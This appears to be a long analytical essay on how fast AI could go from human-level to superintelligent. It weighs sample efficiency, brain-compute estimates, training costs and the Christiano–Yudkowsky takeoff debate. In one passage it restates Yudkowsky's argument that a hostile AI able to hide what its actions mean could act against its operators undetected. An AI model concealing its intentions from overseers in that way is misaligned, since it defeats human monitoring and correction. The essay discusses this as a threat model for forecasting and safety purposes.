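Atari video games have long been the standard test. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the amount of play needed to reach a given score had been halving every 10 to 18 months. Researchers later concentrated on Atari 100k, which allows only about two hours of play per game. In 2023 Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reported better-than-human performance on it. Their program used larger networks, along with other changes that let them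 learn efficiently, and didn't plan with a learned model.

EfficientZero V2, a system from 2024 that does plan with a learned model, had a median score 1.29 times the human one. It beat people at 15 of the 26 games, mostly ones that require fast reactions and give frequent rewards. In Private Eye, where a player must search for a long time before earning much, it scored about 100 against a human score of nearly 70,000. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. During training, it practised entirely inside its own model of the game.

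So in narrow settings, neural networks have already learned from about as little outside experience as people do. Byrnes objects to counting only outside experience. The board-game program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules and played the rest in its "head", Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how such systems learn.

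He adds that a person who is replaying a memory or imagining a chess game pays little attention to anything else. Human replay therefore takes time that could have been used to take in new data, and can't multiply a lifetime's experience many times over. When a commenter asked whether the brain might run most of its simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, Byrnes said he did not find that plausible. If he is right, people need far less practice, real or imagined, than these programs do, and the existing programs have not closed the gap he has in mind.

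### Large brains and small models

Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same performance. Knoche notes that the human brain has about 150 trillion connections, while one of the largest LLMs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, reportedly has around 10 trillion parameters. If one connection is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times as large. A person has many connections but only a lifetime of data, whereas AI companies can always buy more text and have good reason to keep their models small and cheap to run.

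The difference is much larger in cars. Tesla's in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters, and the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many connections. Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulations of the road, so Knoche suspects that the systems need so many miles because the network in the car is small.

Patel replies that size can't explain the gap in language. This follows from the scaling law described earlier, which has one error term for model size (A/Nᵃ) and one for the amount of text (B/Dᵇ). When a developer divides compute optimally between the two, the first term is b/a times the second. DeepMind estimated a at about 0.34 and b at about 0.28, which makes the first term 0.82 times the second. An infinitely large model would have no first term, so the second could grow to 1.82 times its former size without increasing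 the total error. The developer could then reduce the text by a factor of 1.82 to the power of 1/0.28, or about 8.5.

Many developers train smaller models on more text than they would under this division, so they could cut their training data by a factor of more than 8.5 by making their models larger. But even a 50-fold reduction would be small compared with a ratio of 100,000. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

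Readers of Patel's essay pointed out a weakness in this argument. It is about how much text a network needs to predict text as well as an LLM does, but people are far worse than LLMs at predicting text. A very large network might reach human-level understanding from much less text, even if its predictions were never as good. Byrnes accepts that the view of brains as similar to enormous LLMs is self-consistent, but he rejects it because the brain keeps learning throughout life, doesn't learn by true imitation, and has circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

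### What evolution supplied

Evolution could also have given people a head start. Patel answers that the genome is far too small to hold a trained network, as the earlier calculation showed, so evolution could have supplied little more than the settings and goals of the learning process.

Knoche agrees that this is where to look. He doubts that the brain's rule for changing its connections is better than backpropagation, because living cells must work with slow, noisy, local signals and computer chips do not. The inborn rewards may matter more. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which had a built-in reward for finding anything new, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection, including some that earlier programs had failed at. Curiosity of this kind takes few instructions to describe, but other human drives may result from long and very specific selection, and Knoche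 expects that developers would need a lot of computing power to find substitutes.

### Language models trained on a child's share of words

The most direct way to test an explanation of the gap is to train a language model on as few words as a child hears. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, which limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. The 2026 contest, announced in February, adds Dutch and Chinese to the English of earlier years (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

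*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results of the first three contests and related studies. The main test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The best model trained on 10 million words was correct 81 percent of the time, and the best trained on 100 million was correct 86 percent of the time. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and their pooled answers score 96 percent.

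By this measure, most of the learning happens within the first 10 million words, and training on as much language as a child encounters brings a network fairly close to human performance. The trillions of further tokens must mainly improve other things, such as factual knowledge and skill at writing and programming.

The models do much worse on rarer constructions, which linguists study because children master them after hearing few examples or none. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent on a test of these constructions, where guessing would give 50. Such models hardly beat chance at forming questions, even when trained on 50 million words. A child has heard about that many words by the age of five, when several studies find adult-like grammar. The models also typically go through their training text several times, in some cases ten.

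Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent difference between models trained on conversations with children and models trained on Wikipedia. They infer that networks and children learn by different kinds of computation. This supports Byrnes's claim that the brain does something LLMs don't. But the difference might be an inborn bias towards certain kinds of grammar, as Noam Chomsky has long argued, rather than a better general-purpose algorithm, and such a bias would be of little use for inventing rockets.

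The contests also weaken Knoche's argument from in-context learning. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, considered testing models with prompts instead of further training on each task, but concluded that models trained on so few words do not develop in-context learning reliably. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. That is 20 to 40 times what a 12-year-old has heard, and children pick up new words from a few examples long before they are 12. Networks may learn quickly once these circuits form, but with present methods they need much more language than a child does to reach that point.

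### Whether closing the gap takes more computing power

Even if people have a better learning algorithm, it could be too expensive for a small team to run. Knoche argues that most known ways of learning more from each experience involve more computation, because a system has to update its model of the world, simulate what might happen, and go back over old experiences. The contests offer some support for this, since their organisers found in 2024 that models did better when trained on the same words more times. The next year they limited the number of repetitions so that richer groups would not have an advantage.

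Knoche cites as an example synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method in which a model learns to write new documents related to the ones it has and then trains on both. This gave up to about 60 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text, but finding related documents and writing new ones took extra compute. Knoche expects training an AGI to require at least 1,000 times more compute than the best consumer graphics card can provide, although the finished system might run on one.

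Byrnes expects the opposite. He told Knoche that he bases his low figure mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, rather than on sample efficiency. The gap in sample efficiency still affects how plausible that figure is. Total training compute is the amount of data multiplied by the compute used on each piece, so a learner that needs 100,000 times less data can use 100,000 times as much compute on each piece without raising the total. If it used only 100 times as much on each piece, the total would fall 1,000-fold.

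That calculation works only if an AGI needs less data than an LLM does. If it has to learn from something like a child's visual experience, Knoche's estimate implies that it would have to process more data than an LLM does, and extra processing for each piece would make training enormously expensive. A small team could leave out most of that data if Byrnes is right that blind people show visual experience is unnecessary.

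A few methods save both data and compute. Knoche describes one that first trains a network on artificial moving patterns that follow hidden rules. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared the network for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did, and it then learned up to 1.6 times as fast as a network without this preparation. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes a much larger change, training extremely large networks in very big steps on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. Gwern thinks the brain works this way and that AI could save both data and compute by copying it.

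The BabyLM results do not rule out such a discovery. Contestants may use as much compute as they like within the limits on words and readings, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, yet the entries that used the most did not always win in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that some methods bring gains beyond those that come from using more compute. Those gains are far smaller than the 1,000-fold saving that Byrnes expects, and most of the other methods known to save a lot of data have required extra compute.

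## How much computing power a human-like learner would need

Researchers estimate the brain's computing power by working out how much arithmetic a computer would need to do everything a brain can do. Nobody can measure the brain's computation directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic on stored numbers as chips do.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compared four methods of estimating this after consulting more than 30 experts. He puts most weight on the one that counts signals in the brain. These are electrical pulses, called spikes, that neurons send to one another across connections called synapses. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. Allowing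 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Another method scales up from a task that computers can already do. One image-recognition network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed would take 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith multiplied this by 100 because people recognise images better than the network does, then assumed that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain, though he calls his inputs "very made-up". Similar calculations for the retina range from 10¹² to 10²⁰.

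The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. In principle a brain could compute without erasing so much, but several experts told Carlsmith that the true requirement is far below this limit.

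The fourth method uses the speed at which signals travel around the brain. AI Impacts estimated that speed, compared it with the speed of supercomputers, and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Christiano compared the brain with a $10,000 Nvidia chip and found that the chip could move information at least as well, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He was estimating how much would be sufficient, and a better design than the brain's might need less.

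### Byrnes's lower estimate

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals crossing synapses and chooses low values. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because he thinks the higher figure wrongly assumes that all neurons have as many connections as the large ones in the cortex. He also thinks 1 FLOP per signal is enough, since some of what synapses do may amount to simple "and" and "or" operations. These values give at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

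He then argues that even this is far too high, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a developer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip without imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take vastly longer to do it by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Similarly, one programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to reproduce a 3-megahertz Super Nintendo perfectly, while rougher imitations had run its games on 25-megahertz computers. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. A team that copied the brain without understanding its algorithm would also lose much of this reduction.

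An RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that a computer with one such card could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. His estimate applies about three years after people widely learn how to build such an AGI, which would give them time to make it efficient. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected human-level AI to need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, several thousand times as much, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes notes, though, that they were forecasting an easier test that a huge LLM might pass.

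### The cost of a lifetime of learning

These figures are for running a mind, and training one takes longer. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt used 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a human lifetime. He estimated that this much computation cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

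The total depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. The table assumes each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Compared with GPT-4 | Time on ten H100s | H100s needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/2,000 | 29 days | 21 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 1/200 | 10 months | 210 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/20 | 8 years | 2,100 |
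| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times | 800 years | 210,000 |

Byrnes estimates that training would take 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over 20 years of life, that is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range but consistent with Byrnes's own reasoning.

Ten H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and finish training in 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 58 days. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, in which the ten chips could do only 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Meeting his schedule would require cutting training compute to about 1/4,000 of GPT-4's, using about 40 chips, or getting four times as much useful work out of each chip. Any of these is possible, and Byrnes specified only "ten H100s or whatever".

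Byrnes's suggestion that training on a single gaming card might take many months is harder to defend. At 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, the card would take nearly eight years to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP. Low-precision arithmetic could raise its speed to nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second under ideal conditions and cut the time to about eight months. Without that speedup, an AGI would have to learn with roughly 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 to finish in months.

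Leading companies have far more compute than any of Byrnes's figures require. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

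A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals 100 human lifetimes of computation at 10²⁴ FLOP each, or 5,000 training runs of the size Byrnes expects. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right and one lifetime of computation is enough, companies already have ample hardware and lack only the algorithm. Even if training took 50 times as much computation as Byrnes expects, a well-funded start-up could still afford it, though the hardware would no longer fit in a basement.

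### Memory and connections

A computer must also store the system and read it quickly enough. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 100 terabytes, far more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090. An engineer who works on AI chips raised this problem in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Using a slightly lower synapse count, he calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic but that storing the connections would take about 960 data-centre chips, costing about $24 million.

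Byrnes replies that counting synapses greatly overestimates how much information the brain holds. He guesses that the LLM GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes and that it has 100 times as much verbal knowledge as a person. A person's verbal knowledge would then take up one gigabyte. If that knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. Synapses also do calculations, so the brain may need 1,000 of them for one piece of information that it uses in 1,000 different ways.

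A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised about 9,000 books, and Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. He says this hardly affects his conclusions, but 100 gigabytes would not fit on one RTX 4090. It would fit on ten H100s, which have 800 gigabytes in total. If an AGI needed a byte for every synapse, it would take 1,250 H100s just to hold it.

Reading speed could be a tighter limit than storage. The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read a 10-gigabyte memory 100 times a second, or a 100-gigabyte memory 10 times. Byrnes thinks this is enough because people don't search everything they know with each thought, and often need a reminder before they notice a connection.

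Another commenter argued that compressing the brain's knowledge would make it slower to use, because a compact network has to use nearly all its stored numbers every time, while most connections in a large, sparse network are idle at any moment. He estimated that running a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 RTX 4090 graphics cards because of the limit on how fast they can read memory.

Byrnes answered with a rough comparison between the brain and GPT-3. GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one piece of text and learn from it, whereas the language areas of the cortex might use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the third of a second that a thought takes. If the two do a similar amount of thinking, the brain's enormous number of synapses doesn't reduce the computation it needs. That assumption is very uncertain, since nobody knows how to compare a thought with a step of an LLM.

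The memory objection is stronger for training than for running a finished system. Byrnes accepts that a learner may need much more capacity than its final knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many ideas that turn out to be false. Developers often get better results by training a large model and compressing it than by training a small one. An AGI might therefore fit on a gaming card only after a much larger machine had trained it. Byrnes suspects that this extra record-keeping matters less than 1 percent of the time and that researchers would find ways around it.

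Chips also work inefficiently when they run only one copy of a system. An RTX 4090 can do about 80 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so with a single copy its arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. If 100 copies share the same stored numbers, the chip can read each number once and use it 100 times. The training times in the table assume this more efficient use.

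Byrnes expects developers to train copies in parallel, which would also help fit 20 years of experience into his two-week schedule. That schedule requires the system to learn about 520 times as fast as a person, and he assumes a speed-up of at least 100. But 500 copies with two weeks' experience each may not learn as much as one copy with 20 years' experience. Some things must be learned in order, such as arithmetic before algebra, and a learner that chooses what to explore must first find out what it doesn't know. LLM training is easier to divide up because the text already exists.

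A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thought that connections would be the real limit, because each neuron can reach distant ones in a few steps and chips pass signals less easily. Using an OpenAI model, he estimated that matching the brain's signalling would take 5,000 chips, though he had not checked the calculation. AI Impacts' lower estimate of the brain's signalling would reduce this to between 100 and 3,000. Both figures assume that an AGI has to send signals much as the brain does. Byrnes thinks a programmer could replace a cluster of about 100 neurons with one piece of code that does the same job.

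These objections show that operations per second are a poor measure of what a chip can do with AI. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for comparing chips that also includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The limits set by memory and communication may therefore be easing faster than a count of operations would suggest.

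### One lifetime or all of evolution

A human lifetime may be the wrong comparison, because evolution had already designed the brain before any person began to learn. One commenter asked Greenblatt why an AGI should need only about a lifetime's worth of compute, rather than closer to what evolution used. Greenblatt gave weight to both possibilities, but less to the evolutionary one because evolution seems "insanely inefficient". The commenter replied that evolution also had far more data than any one person gets.

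Even if evolution had needed only a million lifetimes to find the design, at 10²⁴ FLOP each, the search would have taken 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times as much as training Grok 4. A small team could not repeat that search, so it would have to get the design from neuroscience or its own ideas. Byrnes thinks a few programmers could then work out the remaining settings by trial and error.

At Greenblatt's 2025 price, a training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would cost about $13,000, so 100 failed attempts would cost about $1.3 million. If each run took 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 attempts would cost about $67 million. A small team's chances depend on how many full-sized experiments it needs, as well as on the cost of the successful run.

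### Which results would change the estimate most

The largest uncertainty is how much computation training takes compared with running the finished system. Byrnes points out that a human brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing from a baby into a 20-year-old engineer as it does in one year of engineering work. Holden Karnofsky, writing about AI, put the equivalent ratio at several hundred million. A year at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Multiplying by 20 gives 6 × 10²², which a small company could afford, but multiplying by 300 million gives about 10³⁰, far more than anyone has used.

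Some people explain the difference by saying that humans die before they can learn all that their brains could. Carl Shulman has argued that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but that early humans would have died of other causes long before then. On this view, a lifetime's worth of compute would make a brain-sized system about as capable as a person, and more training would make it much more capable. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because people's skills tend to level off with practice.

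An experiment could test Byrnes's estimate fairly cheaply. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a child's first three years come to just under 10²² FLOP, which would have cost less than $7,000 at Greenblatt's price. If a new kind of learner, starting from nothing, reached a three-year-old's general understanding with that much computation, Byrnes's estimate would become much more credible. A failure would be weak evidence about hardware, because the researchers might have used the wrong algorithm.

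Better measurements of neurons would also help. Carlsmith reports that researchers cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally. Byrnes allows 1 FLOP for each spike that crosses a synapse. The AI researcher known as Davidad has argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would put the brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and one very detailed model of a single neuron could imply 10²¹. If a human-like learner had to model neurons in anything like that much detail, a lifetime of learning would take more compute than any company has, and the basement version of the scenario would fail even if somebody found the algorithm.

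## How much work separates a first useful version from superintelligence

Even if an AGI needs very little hardware, takeoff will be slow if researchers must spend many years improving it after it first becomes useful. Byrnes puts the remaining work at 0 to 30 person-years, which 15 people could finish in two years. *AI 2027* puts it at millions of person-years, more than 30,000 times Byrnes's upper figure. This difference reflects an older argument about whether a weaker version of a powerful technology comes first, and how much that version changes the world.

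### Christiano's case for a weaker version first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people want an extremely intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly less intelligent one first. He thought this weaker AI would already transform the world, because it would bring almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one.

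Investors would also have good reason to fund an earlier, weaker AI. Christiano reasoned that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that would transform the world but not take it over, and collected enormous profits. He also expected AIs to become general early. If general ability is very valuable, developers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first general AIs should be weak.

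This argument doesn't depend on LLMs. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt says that Christiano's points apply just as well to a new paradigm and that Byrnes doesn't answer them convincingly. But the argument fails if the weaker AI comes too late for people to make use of it, or if its effects are much smaller than those of the stronger one.

### Yudkowsky's replies

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that some precursor almost always exists but doubted that it does much. He argued that the first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not planes that flew 80 percent slower.

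A nuclear chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size in 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in the same time. A 0.2 percent difference in the design therefore determines whether the reactor works. Yudkowsky used this comparison mainly for AI that improves itself, but he thinks similar thresholds are common. As an example, he asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

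He also argued that an AI's circumstances can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in what it does. A hostile AI that can hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean will probably do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, while one that can hide everything is free to act. People would therefore learn little from the weaker AI about what the stronger one might do.

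Yudkowsky partly agreed about generality. He found it very plausible that the first general AI would have a less sophisticated design than a chimpanzee's brain. But he saw no reason it should take years to go from that to something far more powerful once its developers were excited enough to give it 100 times more compute.

Yudkowsky's broadest objection was that Christiano assumed there would be no secrets left, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of things that people could find out but few have. If the path to AGI is such a secret, one group could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million, even while companies spend trillions on other kinds of AI. Yudkowsky noted that the Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all the research on ways to travel. This objection fits Byrnes's version especially well, since he expects the next paradigm to stay obscure while LLMs attract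 the money.

Christiano answered that big jumps are likely mainly where people have invested little. AlphaGo leapt ahead of other Go programs when DeepMind, a large laboratory, entered a field that individual programmers had led, and he thought even that leap amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected companies to have invested trillions in AI by the time AGI was near, leaving few easy gains. If one AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he argued, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first.

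Christiano also thought that if a prototype could go straight from useless to world-changing, similar but smaller jumps should be happening in other areas. He and Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a bet about Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Christiano expected its annual revenue to start below $10 million and then double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. They didn't settle on a bet, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view yielded few predictions anyone could check before the end of the world.

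Greenblatt thinks events since then slightly favour Christiano. Gradual takeoff implied massive investment in AI before AGI, and that investment has happened, while Yudkowsky's view implied almost nothing about investment. Greenblatt counts this as evidence of about two to one for gradual takeoff, which would lower a 50 percent probability of fast takeoff to 33 percent, and a 90 percent probability to 82 percent. The evidence is weaker still against Byrnes, who can accept that LLMs attract enormous investment and still expect a sudden takeoff from something else.

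### Where Byrnes starts counting

Byrnes counts only the work done after the new paradigm first does something impressive that LLMs can't, which makes his estimate easier to believe than it sounds. A system that learned like a toddler might fascinate specialists, but few businesses would want it when they could use an LLM. A new paradigm must already be very capable before it can compete with LLMs.

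The better LLMs become, the higher this threshold rises and the closer it gets to superintelligence. Byrnes could then be right that the last stretch of work is short, because LLMs would already have done most of what a weaker version of the new paradigm would have done. But by then the world would no longer be much like the present one.

Byrnes expects little work after the threshold mainly because he believes intelligence has a simple core. He adds that a brain-like learner can't easily get human abilities by imitation. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she usually says "huh?" and tries to work out what he meant, rather than repeating it in similar situations. A machine that learns this way has to understand language and ideas before it can do much with them, and Byrnes thinks whatever lets it reach human understanding will also take it further.

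The commenter who suggested that the brain might combine 20 separate innovations asked why the step from the first impressive version to superintelligence shouldn't take a lot of work too. Byrnes answers that the parts of the brain essential for AGI are also essential for doing anything LLMs can't, so a system missing one of them won't be impressive in the first place. That may be true of some parts, but he gives no evidence that it is true of all of them.

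The commenter also questioned whether a learner that doesn't imitate people would pass straight through human level. People learn a great deal from one another, and a brain-like AGI would learn from people too, even if by understanding rather than copying. Its progress might therefore slow as it ran out of things people could teach it.

### The search for a bottleneck

Byrnes imagines developers making a human-level system larger and faster and merging copies of it. They could also make it more curious and less interested in gossip. Yudkowsky similarly imagined developers making a working artificial brain 100 times as large by adding chips, and the brain having some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. Greenblatt agrees that there is plenty of room for improvement above human level.

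Byrnes himself raises an objection in Christiano's style, that developers can use these advantages before AI reaches human level. They could make up for a mediocre algorithm's weaknesses by running it on a huge number of chips or running thousands of copies. By the time the AI reached human level, they would have used up many of the easy improvements.

Byrnes answers that something must still be holding progress back. If size, speed and copying are easy sources of ability, they can't be the bottleneck. Anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name an obstacle that lets the paradigm do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of one. There could instead be 10,000 small obstacles, but he thinks this is unlikely if intelligence has a simple core. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for the brain's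 solution in decades of neuroscience papers.

In July 2026 he added that the long series of LLM improvements is a poor guide here, because the real gains came largely from features of LLMs that brain-like AGI wouldn't share.

Even if a weaker version existed for a while, Byrnes doubts that anyone would put it to wide use. Christiano's argument relies on profits, but a team whose training runs cost little has no urgent need for revenue. Its engineers might choose to make the next model much better instead of preparing the current one for customers. They might also want to study the system first, or have ethical worries about selling it. These reasons could explain a delay of months, but it would be harder to explain why every team with the method turned down large profits for several years.

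### Greenblatt's answer

Greenblatt names efficiency as a bottleneck. He suggests that an early version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat people at some specific tasks. Researchers would then need time to find algorithms as efficient as the brain's.

This early version would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, using his figure of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a lifetime. That is a little less than Grok 4 took, and would have cost about $200 million at 2025 prices, which is affordable for a large AI company but not for a small team. Greenblatt expects somebody to automate big parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

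If efficiency improved at 2.8× a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for LLMs, a 1,000-fold improvement would take nearly seven years. At 10× a year, it would take three. Finishing within Byrnes's two years would require about 32× a year. Byrnes would say that rates measured on LLMs don't apply, and he may be right. Greenblatt thinks researchers could work out the brain's method in outline and then quickly fill in the rest from the neuroscience literature, but he considers this unlikely, especially before AIs can automate AI research.

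Large data centres could also make the takeoff more sudden. If researchers proved a method in small experiments, a company could run it with thousands of times more compute as soon as it had adapted the software. Greenblatt acknowledges that this scaling could be fairly quick if the data centres built for LLMs were available. Progress would depend on the rate of chip production only after that. To outsiders this might look much like Byrnes's scenario, but it would happen inside a large company.

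### Whether imitation would help

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new paradigm with LLMs. Almost every paradigm so far has allowed some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, and he sees no reason a brain-like learner should be an exception. People don't imitate as much as LLMs do, but he thinks a modified human brain would probably perform better if it could also do 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best data. Developers would want those early gains, so useful hybrids would appear sooner and takeoff would be smoother.

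Byrnes thinks the imitation would do harm. He imagines installing a module in Alice's brain that makes her automatically say whatever she has heard Bob say in the same context. The module would interfere with her learning, because she would repeat things instead of noticing that she didn't understand them. He distinguishes this from the ability to predict what Bob would say, which is useful and which people already have. He expects a learner with imitation mixed in to be no better than an LLM, and probably worse. Since his estimate covers only the work done after the new paradigm surpasses LLMs, a hybrid that never surpassed them wouldn't count against it.

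Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than repeat what they have seen. For instance, training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other kinds of tasks. He thinks people learn in a similar way, largely without noticing, but from much less data. He also thinks it matters little whether the brain's algorithm could use human text directly, as long as developers can find some way to benefit from that text.

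Greenblatt has the stronger argument here. Alice's module is a crude way to use imitation, and developers have already found better ones. AlphaStar imitated human games before it played against itself, and reasoning models learn from human text before reinforcement learning improves them. These systems aren't brain-like, so Byrnes could still be right that combining imitation with his kind of learner will fail. But his argument requires every such combination to fail, including simple ones in which a brain-like learner consults an LLM as a person would.

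### What happened in Go and chess

The closest data for testing Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero come from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its strength can be measured in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to outscore the opponent by about ten to one.

According to Greenblatt's reading of DeepMind's results, one version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of about 2400 after 15 hours of training, which would have made it roughly the thousandth-best player in the world. After 40 hours it had reached about 4000, somewhat better than the best human. Nobody had to invent anything in those 25 hours. A brain-like learner that improved the same way in every field would fit Byrnes's suggestion that a single training run might take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent.

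Go and chess programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. Programmers gave them human rules of thumb or trained them on human games, and eventually produced programs not much worse than people. Greenblatt guesses that the original AlphaGo, which started with imitation, also improved more slowly through the human range than AlphaGo Zero did. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander says that chess programs improved gradually and smoothly, but that AlphaGo was a real jump over earlier Go programs.

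These histories differ partly because AlphaGo Zero's 25 hours cover only training, after researchers had found a good method, while the longer history includes their search for one. Byrnes's estimate is about the research left after the first impressive version. Researchers still had years of work ahead of them if the older programs count as that version, but very little if only programs that taught themselves count.

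Byrnes prefers the second comparison. He likens today's LLMs to the older Go programs, and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that if this comparison holds, LLMs should be able to automate a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm arrives, because the older Go programs played quite well. The new paradigm would then take a year or two, and enormous computing power, to beat the best humans. That could still be a fast takeoff, but very different from a small team surprising an unprepared world. Byrnes had already called the comparison imperfect.

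Go is also unusually easy for a machine to teach itself. Every game has a definite result, and a program can easily play millions of them. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* noted that in most fields, failed experiments are expensive and data are limited. AlphaGo Zero shows that human level is not a natural stopping point for a learning algorithm, but it is weak evidence about how fast a machine could learn to run a company.

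### How much compute it takes to cross the human range

Greenblatt measures the human range in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people's abilities vary. He develops the method in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, using the example of a profession with 2 million members. Someone two standard deviations above the median would rank about 50,000th, someone four above would rank 63rd, and someone five above would be just better than the best person in the profession.

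In Go, he places a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the median, the best human at about 4.5, and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. Going from skilled to strongly superhuman is a gain of 5.5 standard deviations. The question is how much effective compute that gain requires, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

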